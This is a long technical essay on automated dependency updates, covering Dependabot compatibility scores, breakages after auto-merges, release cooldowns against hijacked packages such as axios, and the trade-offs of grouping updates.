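CI failures offer another check on *b*. In data collected by Rombaut and colleagues, about 12% of Dependabot pull requests with at least one build check failed, in projects whose main branch had been passing. If every failure were a real breakage and tests caught only 47% of breakages, about a quarter of all updates would break something, as would 15% of those that passed. This is pessimistic because the sample includes major releases and some failures have nothing to do with the update. Even so, *b* could easily be higher than 5%.

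### Dependabot's compatibility score

Maintainers of a project with weak tests might hope to rely on other projects' tests. Dependabot offers a version of this by displaying a compatibility score on its pull requests. The score is the percentage of projects whose CI passed when the bot proposed the same update to them.

A result counts only if the project has CI, its tests were passing before the update, and it is moving between exactly the same two versions. An update of `mongodb` from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5 has a separate score from one from 2.3.3 to 2.3.5. With fewer than five results, the pull request displays the score as "unknown". A result counts even if nobody has merged the update or run it with real users.

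Rombaut and colleagues gathered 579,206 Dependabot pull requests, opened between June 2017 and June 2021, and 618,045 score records. They found that scores are usually missing, since fewer than five projects had contributed a result in 83% of the records. Projects using the same library start from so many different old versions that few make the same update. Pooling all the old versions within the same major version would raise the share of updates with at least five results from 17% to 68%, but it would also mix slightly different updates.

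When a score does appear, it is usually high. Of the scores with enough results, 76% were above 90%, as were 89% of those for updates that the researchers could match to pull requests in their sample. A maintainer learns very little from the difference between a score of 97% and one of 100%.

The scores are also based on small samples. Five passes out of five appears as 100% and 99 out of 100 as 99%, although the second is much better evidence. A Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error on a percentage, shows this difference. If all *n* results passed, the 95% interval starts at n / (n + 3.84).

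| Results | Score displayed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 73 of 73 | 100% | 95% to 100% |
| 99 of 100 | 99% | 95% to 99.8% |

Five straight passes are thus compatible with an update that fails in two out of five projects. Rombaut and colleagues calculated 90% intervals by another method. They found that, for half of the scores with at least five results, one end of the interval was more than 15 percentage points from the score. They recommended that Dependabot display the interval beside the score.

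They also tested whether the score predicted which pull requests developers would merge. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score alone reached 0.62. A model based on the project's own history, such as how many Dependabot updates it had passed and merged before, reached 0.76. These figures reflect developers' choices, which may have been bad, but developers evidently did not rely only on other projects' results.

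### Why weak tests elsewhere do not add up to a strong one

A Wilson interval accounts for the number of results but not their quality. It estimates how often projects' checks pass, not how often the update works. Of the checks they could identify, Rombaut and colleagues classed 11% as useless for judging compatibility, because those checks did jobs such as adding a label or uploading logs instead of testing anything. About 1% of the pull requests counted towards scores had only checks like these, and 94% of those pull requests passed.

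Suppose, though, that every contributing project has ordinary tests that catch 47% of breakages. If each project's tests missed breakages independently of the others, five projects would all miss the same breakage only about 4% of the time, so their pooled results would catch about 96%.

But test suites tend to miss the same things. Most projects use a library's popular functions and test the obvious cases, so their suites all miss faults in rarely used functions. In an extreme case, half of all breakages are in well-tested functions, where each suite catches 94%, and the other half are in functions that no suite tests. Each suite still catches 47% overall. Five suites together catch almost everything in the first half and nothing in the second, for a total of 50%. At a 5% breakage rate, the chance that a green update is broken falls from 2.7% with one suite to 2.6% with five. Adding more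 projects would not raise the total above 50%.

Most libraries presumably fall between these cases. Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye (2025), in *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, measured how much borrowed tests add. Their prototype, Pin-Freshener, downloads the published test suites of other projects that use the library and runs them against both the old and the new version. This is better than just counting passes, because running the same tests on both versions ties a new failure to the update. Adding one to five suites increased coverage of the library by 35–100% relative to a single project's suite. But because the increase is relative, a library whose coverage doubles from 20% to 40% is still 60% untested.

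Availability is a problem here too. Pin-Freshener could supply at least five passing outside suites to only about 15% of users who could remove a known vulnerability by updating. Vikram and colleagues say that passing suites add confidence, but do not claim that they guarantee a safe update. They also point out that not updating carries risk. In their data, 10% of the available minor and patch updates would have reduced known vulnerabilities, while 3% would have introduced new ones.

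Other projects' tests help least with whatever is unusual about a project. If the other users of `mongodb` never sort by date, a hundred passing builds from them don't show whether the website's front page still works. One test that loads the article list and checks its order would have caught the problem with the 2.1 update.

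## What has broken after updates merged themselves?

Automatic merges must break things fairly often, but very few public accounts describe it. In an older sample, He and colleagues found that automation merged 8% of the Dependabot pull requests that went through. If the same share held in 2025, and 2.7% of those merges were broken, there would have been about 30,000 bad merges that year. Both percentages are rough, and most of the faults would be minor. Even so, aside from a failure at Spotify in 2026, it is hard to find a postmortem (an organization's account of an outage) that names an update bot and states that nobody approved the merge.

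Most documented accidents with faulty releases come from related practices, such as servers that install new packages automatically. They show what a bad release can do when nobody reviews it first, but not how often auto-merge causes such accidents.

### A merge that did not wait for the tests

The most direct report comes from a user on Renovate's discussion forum. Their GitLab project let Renovate merge minor and patch updates of npm packages once the releases were three days old. Occasionally the bot merged an update whose tests had failed or were still running, apparently because its own check on the release's age had passed. This resembles the problem that led Renovate to stop counting its internal checks as passes by default.

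The user could not easily reproduce the fault and had no detailed logs. They reported a bad merge rather than an outage, so the case is weak evidence of harm. But auto-merge clearly caused the bad merge, since a person looking at the pull request could have seen that the tests had not passed.

### Faults in code that no test ran

Version 4.13.0 of conda, a package manager popular with scientists who use Python, had a broken import, so one part of the program failed to load code from another. According to notes by the Conda Community, the CI tests for conda and its companion tool conda-build missed the fault because they never ran the affected code.

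The release came out just before a long weekend and reached one of conda's distribution channels ahead of another. The software involved included a maintenance tool that mixed packages from both channels. Mamba, an alternative to conda, accepted different options from conda, so it then exited without an error message, which made the reports hard to debug.

A similar fault can reach users without a merge. GitHub's *Copilot Code Review Failing* (2026) describes an outage on 4 June 2026 in the company's AI code-review service. The service's workflow automatically used the latest release of one dependency, and a new release was incompatible with the environment it ran in. Between 17:30 and 18:55 UTC, an average of 81.6% of review requests failed, about 36,800 in all, and users saw an error on their pull requests. GitHub had fully deployed its mitigation by 19:41.

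A bot with auto-merge might well have prevented this. If the workflow had pinned the dependency's version, the bot would have proposed the new release in a pull request, and even a basic test in the same environment would probably have caught a fault that stopped four-fifths of requests.

### A lockfile that changed unrelated code

Buffer, which makes a tool for scheduling social-media posts, keeps many of its programs in one repository with a shared lockfile. In an undated incident, a person or a bot merged a dependency change meant for a single backend service. The change rewrote the lockfile, so other programs also got different versions of their dependencies. One was the web page for Publish, where customers write and schedule posts. It stuck on its loading screen, and customers could not use it for about 25 minutes.

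Responders quickly traced the fault to code running in the browser, because the backend services were healthy. They merged a revert, but the first deployment had no effect because the revert changed only the lockfile, which did not trigger a rebuild of the web page in Buffer's system. A second deployment fixed the fault.

Buffer did not disclose whether a bot had proposed the change or whether it had merged automatically, so the incident does not count as an auto-merge failure. The company also did not name the package or describe what the tests covered. Still, an update bot working on a shared lockfile could easily cause the same failure. The rebuild problem also affects testing. If a repository runs tests only for folders that changed, the build could pass after the backend service is tested, without any test of the web page.

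Buffer advised looking more closely when a small change alters thousands of lines in a lockfile. A merge rule could enforce that by blocking automatic merges of such updates.

### Versions that work alone and fail together

Two updates that each pass their checks can break the main branch once both have merged, but public postmortems of this are scarce. Related failures are easier to find. *I depended on you and you broke me* (Venturini, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) describes one that took almost three years to appear. In November 2015, a new version of the npm package `ember-cli-qunit` changed the type of object that one of its functions returned, and nothing broke. In August 2018, `broccoli-plugin` began to check objects more strictly and rejected that type. Packages that used both could no longer be installed. The conflict lasted 15 days, during which people downloaded `broccoli-plugin`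 about 384,000 times.

A merge queue would have added nothing here because the first change was already in place when the second arrived. An ordinary test of the second update would have included both.

Greenpeace's websites had a similar conflict. The build automatically fetched a new version of a transitive dependency, while some plugins installed an older copy of the same library. Having both versions crashed PHP, the language the sites run on, in some situations. Developers noticed the fault on test sites and their own machines before it reached the public, and fixed it by choosing one version that every plugin accepted.

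The opposite mistake is to install one update without another that it needs. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel, recalled waking some years ago to find every system there offline. An automatic security update had needed a newer version of the logging program, but the servers skipped that version because it was not labelled as a security fix. The logging program hung and brought down everything else. Finding the cause took hours, and the administrators stopped automatic operating-system updates on all critical systems. A project that auto-merges only security updates also risks merging one update without another that it needs.

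### Releases that their authors withdrew

Fast updates also expose a project to releases that soon disappear. npm lets authors remove a package within 72 hours of publishing it. If the example website merges `mongodb` 2.3.5 within an hour and the authors remove it the next day, the website's lockfile lists a version that no longer exists, and the next clean installation fails. Renovate added its waiting period in 2019 to deal with this problem, as Tanaka and colleagues explain. That was well before malicious releases became the usual reason for waiting.

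Conda-forge maintainers withdraw a faulty package by labelling it as broken, which stops new users from installing it by default, according to *Removing broken packages*. Builds can still download the package if their lockfile contains its direct address. This keeps old builds working, but a project that merged the bad version early may keep installing it without warning. Withdrawal can also be incomplete for new installations. After the conda 4.13.0 release, maintainers corrected the package index to keep people on an earlier version, but mamba continued to use an uncorrected record.

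### How often do bad releases reach projects?

Studies of npm give a better idea of scale than individual accidents, though none of them measures auto-merge directly. Venturini and colleagues took a random sample of 384 packages with tests and tested 3,230 of their past releases, each with the dependency versions that npm would have installed at the time. The tests failed for 1,276 releases. After examining every failure by hand, they attributed 450 of them, or 13.9% of the releases tested, to a dependency. In the sample, 45 packages, or 11.7%, had at least one such failure.

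The failures came from 64 separate cases of a dependency breaking a package. Minor releases caused 28 and patch releases another 28. Renovate's example rule would make most of the 64 eligible for auto-merge, but the study was bound to find few major releases because npm's default settings also accept only minor and patch ones.

Tests revealed all of these failures, so a project that used a lockfile and required those tests to pass before merging would have kept the bad versions out. The packages in the study were vulnerable because they accepted a range of versions, which let npm install a new release without testing it first. The figures are therefore good evidence against untested updates but only indirect evidence against auto-merge.

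Failed tests are not always the dependency's fault. In *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues (2023) studied 93,196 reports that Greenkeeper had opened in 9,632 projects. Greenkeeper opened each report after a new release, within the version range the project accepted, failed the project's CI. It usually then reran the tests with the old version. Because only the dependency had changed, the build should have passed again, but it did so only 32% of the time.

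In the other attempts, the build was probably already broken. The researchers inspected 381 of them and found causes such as syntax or code-style errors (17.6%), incompatible versions of Node, npm or another dependency (13.4%) and lockfiles that did not match the manifest (10.8%). That leaves about 24,000 reports in which the old version passed after the new one had failed. Most of those releases probably broke something, though an unreliable test can also fail once and pass on a second attempt.

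Judging by Greenkeeper's record, a bot that restored the previous version after every failed build would fail to fix the build about two times in three.

When a fault gets past the tests, a project may later downgrade the dependency to an older version. *An Empirical Study of Dependency Downgrades in the npm Ecosystem* (Cogo, Oliva and Hassan, 2019) found 19,651 downgrades in data on 461,548 packages. The publishing platform Ghost, for example, went back to an earlier version of its `mysql` library because the new one handled character sets differently. Another project downgraded `css-loader` because rebuilds had become extremely slow. Some downgrades were only precautions, so the total overstates the number of bad releases.

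The median downgrade came 34.8 days after the update, and only 5.6% came within 24 hours. Cogo and colleagues measured the time until a package published a release with the older version, so part of the delay may be the wait for that next release. Downgrades took about nine times as long when the bad version had arrived through an accepted version range as when developers had changed the version number themselves. The researchers suspect that a deliberate change makes the faulty update easier to find. An auto-merged update falls between the two cases, because it leaves a commit with a date and a version number but nobody on the team remembers making the change.

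### Would a reviewer have stopped them?

Some of these failures would have happened with a person in charge of merging. The table gives a rough judgement on each.

| Failure | How the new version got in | Would a reviewer have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early merges on GitLab (Renovate) | auto-merge | Yes, by waiting for the tests |
| Publish outage (Buffer) | a merge, method not disclosed | Possibly, if the size of the lockfile change stood out |
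| Broken import in conda 4.13.0 (Conda Community) | new conda release | Probably not, without tracing the code |
| Code-review outage (GitHub) | workflow fetched the latest release | There was no pull request to review |
| kernel.org outage (Ryabitsev-Prime) | automatic system update | Probably not, without knowing that the two updates belonged together |

Reviewers usually see a version number and some release notes, which often aren't enough to reveal a breaking change. In the study by Venturini and colleagues, 21.9% of the breaking cases weren't documented in a changelog, issue or pull request. Transitive dependencies caused 57.8% of the cases, and a reviewer is unlikely to read the release notes of a library the project uses only indirectly. Tracing an update's effects through the code, as Hejderup and Gousios did, can take hours, and few maintainers will spend that long on a patch release.

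Auto-merge does change who is around when an update fails. The Office of the Public Guardian, a British public body, advises its software teams against auto-merge because nobody would be responsible for seeing a given change safely into production. It also warns that merges might happen on public holidays or outside working hours. Someone who merges an update by hand, even without reading it, is at least present and knows what has just changed.

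Automation can also spread a bad update everywhere at once. jmason.ie's *Inside DataDog’s $5M Outage (Real-World Engineering Challenges #8)* (2023) infers that the monitoring company Datadog had left automatic Ubuntu updates on. One update bypassed the company's usual staged deployment and broke all its regions within an hour. The hosting company Heroku also had an outage after an automatic Ubuntu update. Heroku took 11 hours to isolate the problem and 23 to resolve it, according to The Pragmatic Engineer (2025).

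Neither case involved a pull request, but a company with hundreds of repositories under one auto-merge rule has a similar weakness, because all of them could merge the same faulty release on the same morning. With manual review, busy reviewers would spread those merges over several days, and the first team to hit the fault could warn the others.

### Why are there so few public cases?

Cautious auto-merge rules may merge very little. The team behind GOV.UK, the British government's website, built a service to merge selected Dependabot updates. It merged one pull request in its first three months, according to *Ignore subdependencies* (2023). The service rejected any update that also changed a transitive dependency outside an approved list, and most updates did.

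Small failures also leave few records. If an update breaks a page on the example website, a developer will probably restore the old version without writing about it. Companies tend to publish postmortems only for outages that customers noticed, and these mostly describe what broke and how staff fixed it. They may leave out who or what merged the change, as Buffer's did.

Better data exists, but much of it is private. By 2021, Renovate's free app was running on almost 200,000 repositories. Its operators were already collecting the results of tests, deployments and rollbacks to estimate whether a release was safe, according to the description of a FOSDEM talk, *Early warning signs for open source breakages*. Matching those rollbacks to automatically merged updates would give a much better estimate of the accident rate than postmortems can.

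## How long should a bot wait before taking a new release?

Better tests could catch most accidental faults, but malicious releases are much harder to test for. An attacker can keep all of a library's expected behaviour and add something no test checks for, such as copying passwords, and auto-merge then puts the malicious code into production.

The usual defence is a cooldown, in the hope that someone else finds the problem first. A three-day wait would have kept out nearly all documented malicious releases that attackers published from stolen accounts. But probably no wait that a project would accept is long enough to stop a patient attacker.

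### Malware that runs before the tests

Most malicious packages do their damage before any test starts. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), which presents a scanner called PyGuard for Python's package registry, PyPI, found that 94.4% of malicious packages attacked during installation and another 4.2% when a program loaded them.

CI has to install a new version to test it, so any harmful code in it runs on the build machine, where it may find passwords and access keys. Closing the pull request afterwards does not undo that. A cooldown should therefore delay the bot's proposal as well as the merge. Dependabot does not open a pull request until the wait is over, and by default Renovate does not create a branch until then either, according to Renovate's *Minimum Release Age*.

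### Three hours of axios

The clearest recent case is axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the lead maintainer's account of how the attacker got in. The attacker posed as a company founder, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then set up a video meeting. During the meeting, a message said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The "update" was malware that gave the attacker the maintainer's npm login.

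The attacker published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026 and a second bad version, 0.30.4, for the older release line at about 01:00. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) compared 1.14.1 with the genuine 1.14.0 and found identical source code. The only meaningful change was a new dependency, `plain-crypto-js`. No axios code used it, so tests of axios would have given the same results for both versions.

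npm automatically runs any installation script that a package includes. The one in `plain-crypto-js` downloaded a program that let the attacker run commands on the machine. It then deleted itself and swapped in a clean manifest, so a later inspection of the folder would find nothing odd.

Outsiders detected the attack at about 01:00. Users opened issues on GitHub to warn others, and the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete them. Another axios maintainer contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15 by the maintainer's timeline, or about 03:40 by Datadog's. The first bad version was available for around three hours. An update bot that ran every hour would have found it at least twice. A bot that ran once a day, at a random time, would have had about a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

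OpenAI was one of the victims. Its report *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how a workflow for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate that shows an app comes from OpenAI. The company concluded that the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It blamed the workflow's configuration, which referred to an outside component by a movable label instead of a fixed version and set no minimum age for new packages.

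Sometimes the attacker is the library's own maintainer. In 2022 the maintainer of two npm libraries, `colors` and `faker`, released destructive updates as a protest. Checking who had published them would not have helped, because the account was genuine. But an update that openly breaks programs is easier to test for than a hidden theft, and people are likely to complain about it quickly.

### From withdrawn packages to stolen accounts

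Renovate's original delay, `stabilityDays`, was meant to guard against withdrawn packages, not malicious ones. In June 2019, another update bot, Depfu, started delaying releases to send users fewer pull requests. Security became the main reason only in 2025, when Dependabot and several package managers added delays within a few months of one another. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) gives most of these dates.

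| Tool | Delay available from | Name of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Renovate | 2019 | `stabilityDays`, now `minimumReleaseAge` |
| Dependabot | July 2025 | `cooldown` |
| pnpm (JavaScript) | September 2025 | `minimumReleaseAge` |
| Yarn (JavaScript) | September 2025 | `npmMinimalAgeGate` |
| Bun (JavaScript) | October 2025 | `minimumReleaseAge` |
| uv (Python) | December 2025 | `exclude-newer` |
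| npm (JavaScript) | February 2026 | `min-release-age` |

The date for uv is when it added support for delays such as "one week"; it could already ignore anything published after a fixed date. A delay set in the package manager covers more installs than a delay set in the bot, because it also applies when a developer installs something by hand.

At first, most of these delays were off by default. Dependabot had no default delay until 14 July 2026, when GitHub introduced a three-day wait for every package system that Dependabot supports. Projects can choose another period or opt out. Version 11 of pnpm waits one day by default, and Renovate's recommended configuration now includes a three-day wait for npm packages.

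### How many days are enough?

A wait of *w* days helps only if someone catches the bad release within *w* days of its publication. If detection takes longer, the wait only postpones the harm.

A four-hour wait would have been enough to avoid the bad versions of axios, and a seven-day wait would have ended more than six and a half days after npm removed them. GitHub gives a similar example from September 2025, when an attacker published malicious versions of `chalk`, `debug` and about a dozen other npm packages, which together get more than two billion downloads a week. Those versions were available for about two hours.

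*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides the best test of different waits. It reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which the attacker used a maintainer's stolen account or publishing token to release malicious versions of an existing package. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a three-day wait would have kept out 40, the same number as a seven-day wait, because those 40 were all removed within two and a half days. The removal time of the other release is unknown.

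These releases came in batches, and all five that outlasted one day came from two of the 12 attacks. A one-day wait therefore failed in one attack out of six.

William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, got a less impressive result from a different list, in which eight of ten attacks did their damage within a week. Willison's *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* quotes Woodruff's concession that cooldowns "won't stop all attackers". Both lists probably make cooldowns look more effective than they are, because they include only discovered attacks. Santos-Grueiro also left out attackers who took over a project's own release process.

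The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools common on Linux, was slower. A contributor spent a long time winning the trust of the project's maintainer and then planted a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's machines. The backdoored release had been public for about five weeks when Andres Freund exposed it on 29 March 2024. A project with a seven-day wait would have adopted the release about four weeks before then. Even the 21-day wait that the security company Snyk builds into its automatic upgrades would have ended about two weeks before the backdoor was exposed.

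Three days therefore looks like a sensible minimum, and waiting seven adds protection with little downside for updates that nobody needs urgently. A wait long enough to catch the XZ Utils backdoor would have to be more than five weeks, which would delay every routine bug fix as well. An attacker who knew the usual wait could also write code that stayed dormant until it was over.

### What projects choose

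Few projects chose a delay before it became the default. Tanaka and colleagues followed 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, from the cooldown's launch in July 2025 to the end of April 2026. Only 135, about 9%, adopted it. None had dropped it entirely by the end, although three removed it temporarily when Dependabot stopped opening pull requests.

Two of the researchers read the commits and discussions behind each adoption. They could identify a motive in 92 cases, and security was at least part of it in 83. In 43 of those, the maintainers were responding to a warning from a linter, a program that checks files for mistakes and risky settings.

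A project can set a different cooldown for each package system it uses, such as npm or Docker. The researchers found 251 of these settings still in place at the end of the study period. Nearly all had a single general cooldown, and 64.3% of those were seven days. The rest ranged from two to 42 days. Fewer than a tenth had separate cooldowns for major, minor or patch releases.

Seven days may be popular more because of a linter than because of evidence about attacks. Zizmor, one of the linters that prompted these adoptions, by default flags any Dependabot cooldown shorter than seven days. Projects in the study that lengthened a general delay always went from three or four days to seven. Tanaka and colleagues say their data do not show which period is best.

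Projects with auto-merge have the most to gain from a delay, since nobody looks at an update before it goes live, but they were not clearly more likely to have one. Of the projects that adopted a cooldown, 20.0% had used GitHub's auto-merge on at least one Dependabot pull request, compared with 13.4% of the others. The gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences, such as the number of contributors. By this measure, about one project in seven auto-merged some updates, and most of these projects had no cooldown. The new default probably helped them more than ten months of voluntary adoption did.

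### What does waiting cost?

Waiting delays good releases too. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) objects that projects will wait longer for bug fixes and for patches to known vulnerabilities, and doubts that the delay achieves much in return. The record on stolen accounts is fairly good evidence against that doubt, but the objection about late fixes is harder to dismiss.

Dependabot and Renovate both reduce this drawback by exempting security updates, which they propose at once. But a bot can recognize a security update only after someone has published the vulnerability. If `mongodb`'s maintainers quietly fix a vulnerability in an ordinary patch release, the bot treats the release as routine and holds it back. The exemption also weakens the protection that waiting provides, because a project that auto-merges security updates may take a fix released only minutes earlier.

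Waiting can also make a bot adopt a bug that the library's maintainers have already fixed. Renovate counts the days separately for each version. Suppose `mongodb` 2.3.5 comes out on Monday with a bug, and 2.3.6 fixes it on Tuesday. With a three-day wait, Renovate proposes 2.3.5 on Thursday, while 2.3.6 is still too new. If the project auto-merges updates, its website runs with a known bug until Friday. The developers of Dart's package manager are discussing whether to skip a version when another comes out soon after it.

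For accidental vulnerabilities, a few days make little difference. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) measured the time from the first release of a vulnerable npm package to the publication of the vulnerability, and found a median of about 71 months. No cooldown is long enough to reveal such a vulnerability before adoption, a limit that Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* also notes. By the same figures, a project has often been running the vulnerable code for years, so another week adds little exposure until attackers learn of the vulnerability. After that, every day matters, so the exemption is worth having despite its gap.

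*Manage dependencies with Dependabot*, a guide for developers of GOV.UK, suggests a cooldown of three days for most packages and seven days for infrastructure tools. It also cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that teams should apply updates as soon as possible, and ideally automatically. These recommendations are compatible if security fixes go through at once and only routine updates wait.

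The guide also suggests checking for routine updates only once a month. That already delays the average release by about two weeks, so a three-day cooldown adds relatively little. The cooldown is still useful because without it the monthly check could pick up a release that was an hour old.

### Releases that get around the wait

A cooldown in the bot does not cover everything a project installs. Renovate checks the age of the dependencies it proposes, but the package manager chooses the transitive ones when it regenerates the lockfile. If the example website used axios only through another library, an update to that library could have brought in the bad version. Renovate now gives npm a cut-off date to prevent this. If the lockfile already contains something newer than that date, npm fails, and Renovate tries again without the cut-off. Renovate's maintainers recommend also setting a minimum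 age in the package manager.

The package manager's waiting period may not block every new release. By default, pnpm waits one day, but it allows a release less than a day old if no older version meets the project's version requirements. According to Santos-Grueiro, recent versions of pnpm enforce the wait strictly only if the user sets it explicitly.

A bot can also get a release's age wrong. For GitHub Actions components, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying commit, so code committed 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day check. A project could also wait a week and still get malware if it installs from a mirror, a server that duplicates a registry for faster downloads. Copies of a malicious package can survive on mirrors after the registry removes it. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on major PyPI mirrors, with over 200,000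 downloads of these leftover copies.

A minimum release age protects only the machines configured to enforce it. After the axios attack, OpenAI began rolling out this setting across the company. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that in May, malware from another set of npm packages reached two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from code repositories. Those devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

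### If everyone waits, who finds the problem?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* makes the most awkward objection to cooldowns, that cautious projects depend on less careful ones to install a bad release, get hacked and raise the alarm. If that is how people find malicious releases, cooldowns will protect less as they become more common, because if everyone waited seven days, the first hacks would only be delayed by a week.

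Defenders of cooldowns reply that security companies and maintainers often find malicious releases without needing a victim. The axios case gives this some support. Outsiders detected the attack about 40 minutes after the first bad release. Datadog Security Labs attributes the warnings that the attacker deleted to an employee of StepSecurity, a security company, and a maintainer got npm to act. But ordinary users were installing the bad version during this time, so we can't tell from this case how quickly anyone would have noticed the attack without them.

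Studies of automatic scanners are better evidence, because the scanners examine packages directly. *MalGuard* (2025) reports a trial on all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks. The scanner flagged 144, and human reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a similar trial on 91,949 packages over 37 days. That scanner found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms a day, few enough for a registry's staff to check by hand.

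Scanning is also fast enough to finish within a short cooldown. PyGuard took an average of 34 seconds per package, so one machine could scan about 2,500 packages a day, roughly the daily number in the 37-day trial. It found 219 previously unidentified malicious packages on PyPI, and the registry's staff confirmed and removed all of them. Scanners can therefore find malware without someone first falling victim to it, but malicious packages can stay on a registry until someone runs the right scanner.

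These counts exclude malware that the scanners missed. Many of the packages they caught were probably new, with no projects depending on them yet, so an update bot would never propose them. A hijacked release of a popular library may be harder to spot. Datadog Security Labs notes that its own scanner and others like it detect an attack only if someone has written a rule for the signs that attack leaves.

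XZ Utils is the objectors' best example. According to Maric, a developer who has written about the case, Freund noticed that a login service was using surprising amounts of processor time, even when connections failed immediately. Freund traced the cause to the compression library. The discovery depended on someone running the compromised version and looking closely at how it behaved. If everyone waited, crude malware that runs during installation would probably still be detected almost as well, but a backdoor like this one could well take longer to discover.

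The free-rider essay proposes that registries do the waiting instead. Each new release would sit in an upload queue before anyone could install it by default. Scanners and volunteers could examine it, and the registry could notify all the project's maintainers, who would recognize a release that none of them had made. Projects would not have to configure anything, and a developer who installed a package by hand would get the same protection. The registry would need staff to let urgent fixes through early.

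Debian, a version of Linux, already works somewhat like this. New packages first go to a branch called unstable, where willing users can try them, and usually spend two to ten days there before moving to the testing branch. The community-run Ruby package server gem.coop has a smaller version of this in beta. It holds back new releases for 48 hours for anyone who installs from its cooldown address.

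## How do maintainers group updates and choose which may merge alone?

A cooldown filters out some bad releases, but a project still receives a steady stream of good ones. Dependabot opened more than 75 million pull requests in 2022, according to GitHub's *A smarter, quieter Dependabot* (2023). Maintainers can reduce the work by grouping several updates into one pull request or by letting some updates merge automatically. Most large teams with written policies do both.

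### What the notifications cost

Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Disturb Me*, interviewed 21 developers about bots that act on pull requests, including Dependabot and Greenkeeper. Noise was the most common complaint, raised by twelve developers. Eight said bots acted too often or at the wrong moment, and one described a bot that "keeps opening up all the pull requests that I do not need". Developers also said they overlooked colleagues' comments among the automated ones. The researchers recruited partly from people who had already posted about bots, so the interviews are better evidence of why developers complain than of how many do.

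Rombaut and colleagues found that once a project had received its first report of a failed update from Greenkeeper, the bot opened about half of the project's new issues. Bots wrote 354,901 comments on these reports and people wrote 10,724. Greenkeeper commented again whenever the library published another version, and in most cases the new version failed too. Developers commented on 9.3% of the bot's reports, compared with 74.6% of other issues. In a fifth of their comments on the bot's reports, they called the report a false alarm.

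Limiting updates to reduce noise can also block security updates. GOV.UK once gave Dependabot a custom configuration that inadvertently disabled some of them. A low limit on open pull requests later contributed to incidents in which security updates could not get through, according to *Manage dependencies with Dependabot*.

### What grouping saves and what it costs

GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* describes GCToolkit, a Java library from Microsoft. By July 2026, 92 of its 578 commits were Dependabot version bumps. The maintainers switched from daily to monthly checks and added a group:

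```yaml
groups:
  monthly-batch:
    patterns:
      - "*"
```

The maintainers chose the name `monthly-batch`, and the asterisk matches every dependency. Ten available updates now produce one pull request and one CI run instead of ten of each. Security updates still arrive separately and immediately. The old configuration also covered only the components of the project's CI workflows, so the bot had never proposed routine updates to the Java libraries.

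One bad update in a group holds up the rest. Suppose 5% of updates fail CI when tested alone, and failures are independent. A group of *n* updates then passes with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% for 20 updates.

| How 20 updates arrive | Chance that a given pull request passes | Updates ready to merge after the first run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate pull requests | 95% | 19 |
| 4 groups of 5 | 77% | 15.5 |
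| 2 groups of 10 | 60% | 12 |
| 1 group of 20 | 36% | 7 |

If updates fail independently at the 12% rate in the Dependabot data that Rombaut and colleagues collected, a group of 20 would pass about 8% of the time.

A developer then has to find the update that failed. They can test half the group, then half of whichever half failed, and find a single bad update among 20 in at most five more runs. In about a quarter of such groups, at least two updates fail and the search takes longer. This still uses fewer CI runs than 20 separate pull requests would, so grouping mostly saves machine time but takes more of a developer's time. Open edX's *Use Renovate to update dependencies* weighed the same tradeoff for an online-learning platform. Greenkeeper's separate pull requests had made it easy to see which package broke a test, but there were too many to review.

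A passing group is also more likely to contain a broken update than a single passing update is to be broken. If 2.7% of passing updates are broken, as estimated earlier, about 42% of passing groups of 20 contain at least one broken update. Grouping does not change how many broken updates a project merges over a year, but maintainers must now find each one among up to 20 updates, and reverting the merge removes the good updates as well.

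Grouping helps when libraries belong together, because the independence assumption fails for them. By default, Renovate groups sibling packages from known families that are released together, such as those of the web framework Angular. On the example website, grouping `mongodb` with `login-store` would have tested the two new versions together and caught the login failure.

### Groupings that limit the damage

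Renovate's *Noise Reduction* warns that "sometimes you're better off getting a single PR per dependency" and suggests grouping related packages, such as all those for one linter. GOV.UK's guide likewise puts testing tools in one group and linting tools in another. If the linting group fails, the developer has only a few packages to check, and the testing updates can still be merged.

Many teams also keep major releases out of the group because they are the most likely to need changes to the project's own code. A major release in a group of 20 would often delay 19 easy updates until the migration was done.

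For repositories that hold many programs, jvt.me's *A few tips for optimising Renovate for multi-team monorepos* (2025) recommends a group for each project, so that one team's broken build does not block everyone else. Since February 2026, Dependabot has also offered the option of updating the same library in every directory with one pull request. In a repository with twelve services, this replaces twelve near-identical pull requests with one, but a failure in one service holds back the update for the other eleven. This option therefore suits a repository with a single owner better than one that several teams share.

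### Which updates may merge alone?

Most policies decide which updates may merge alone using some mix of the version number, the dependency's role, its origin and the quality of the repository's tests. Renovate advises auto-merging whatever a developer would have merged anyway, but that is too vague for a program to apply.

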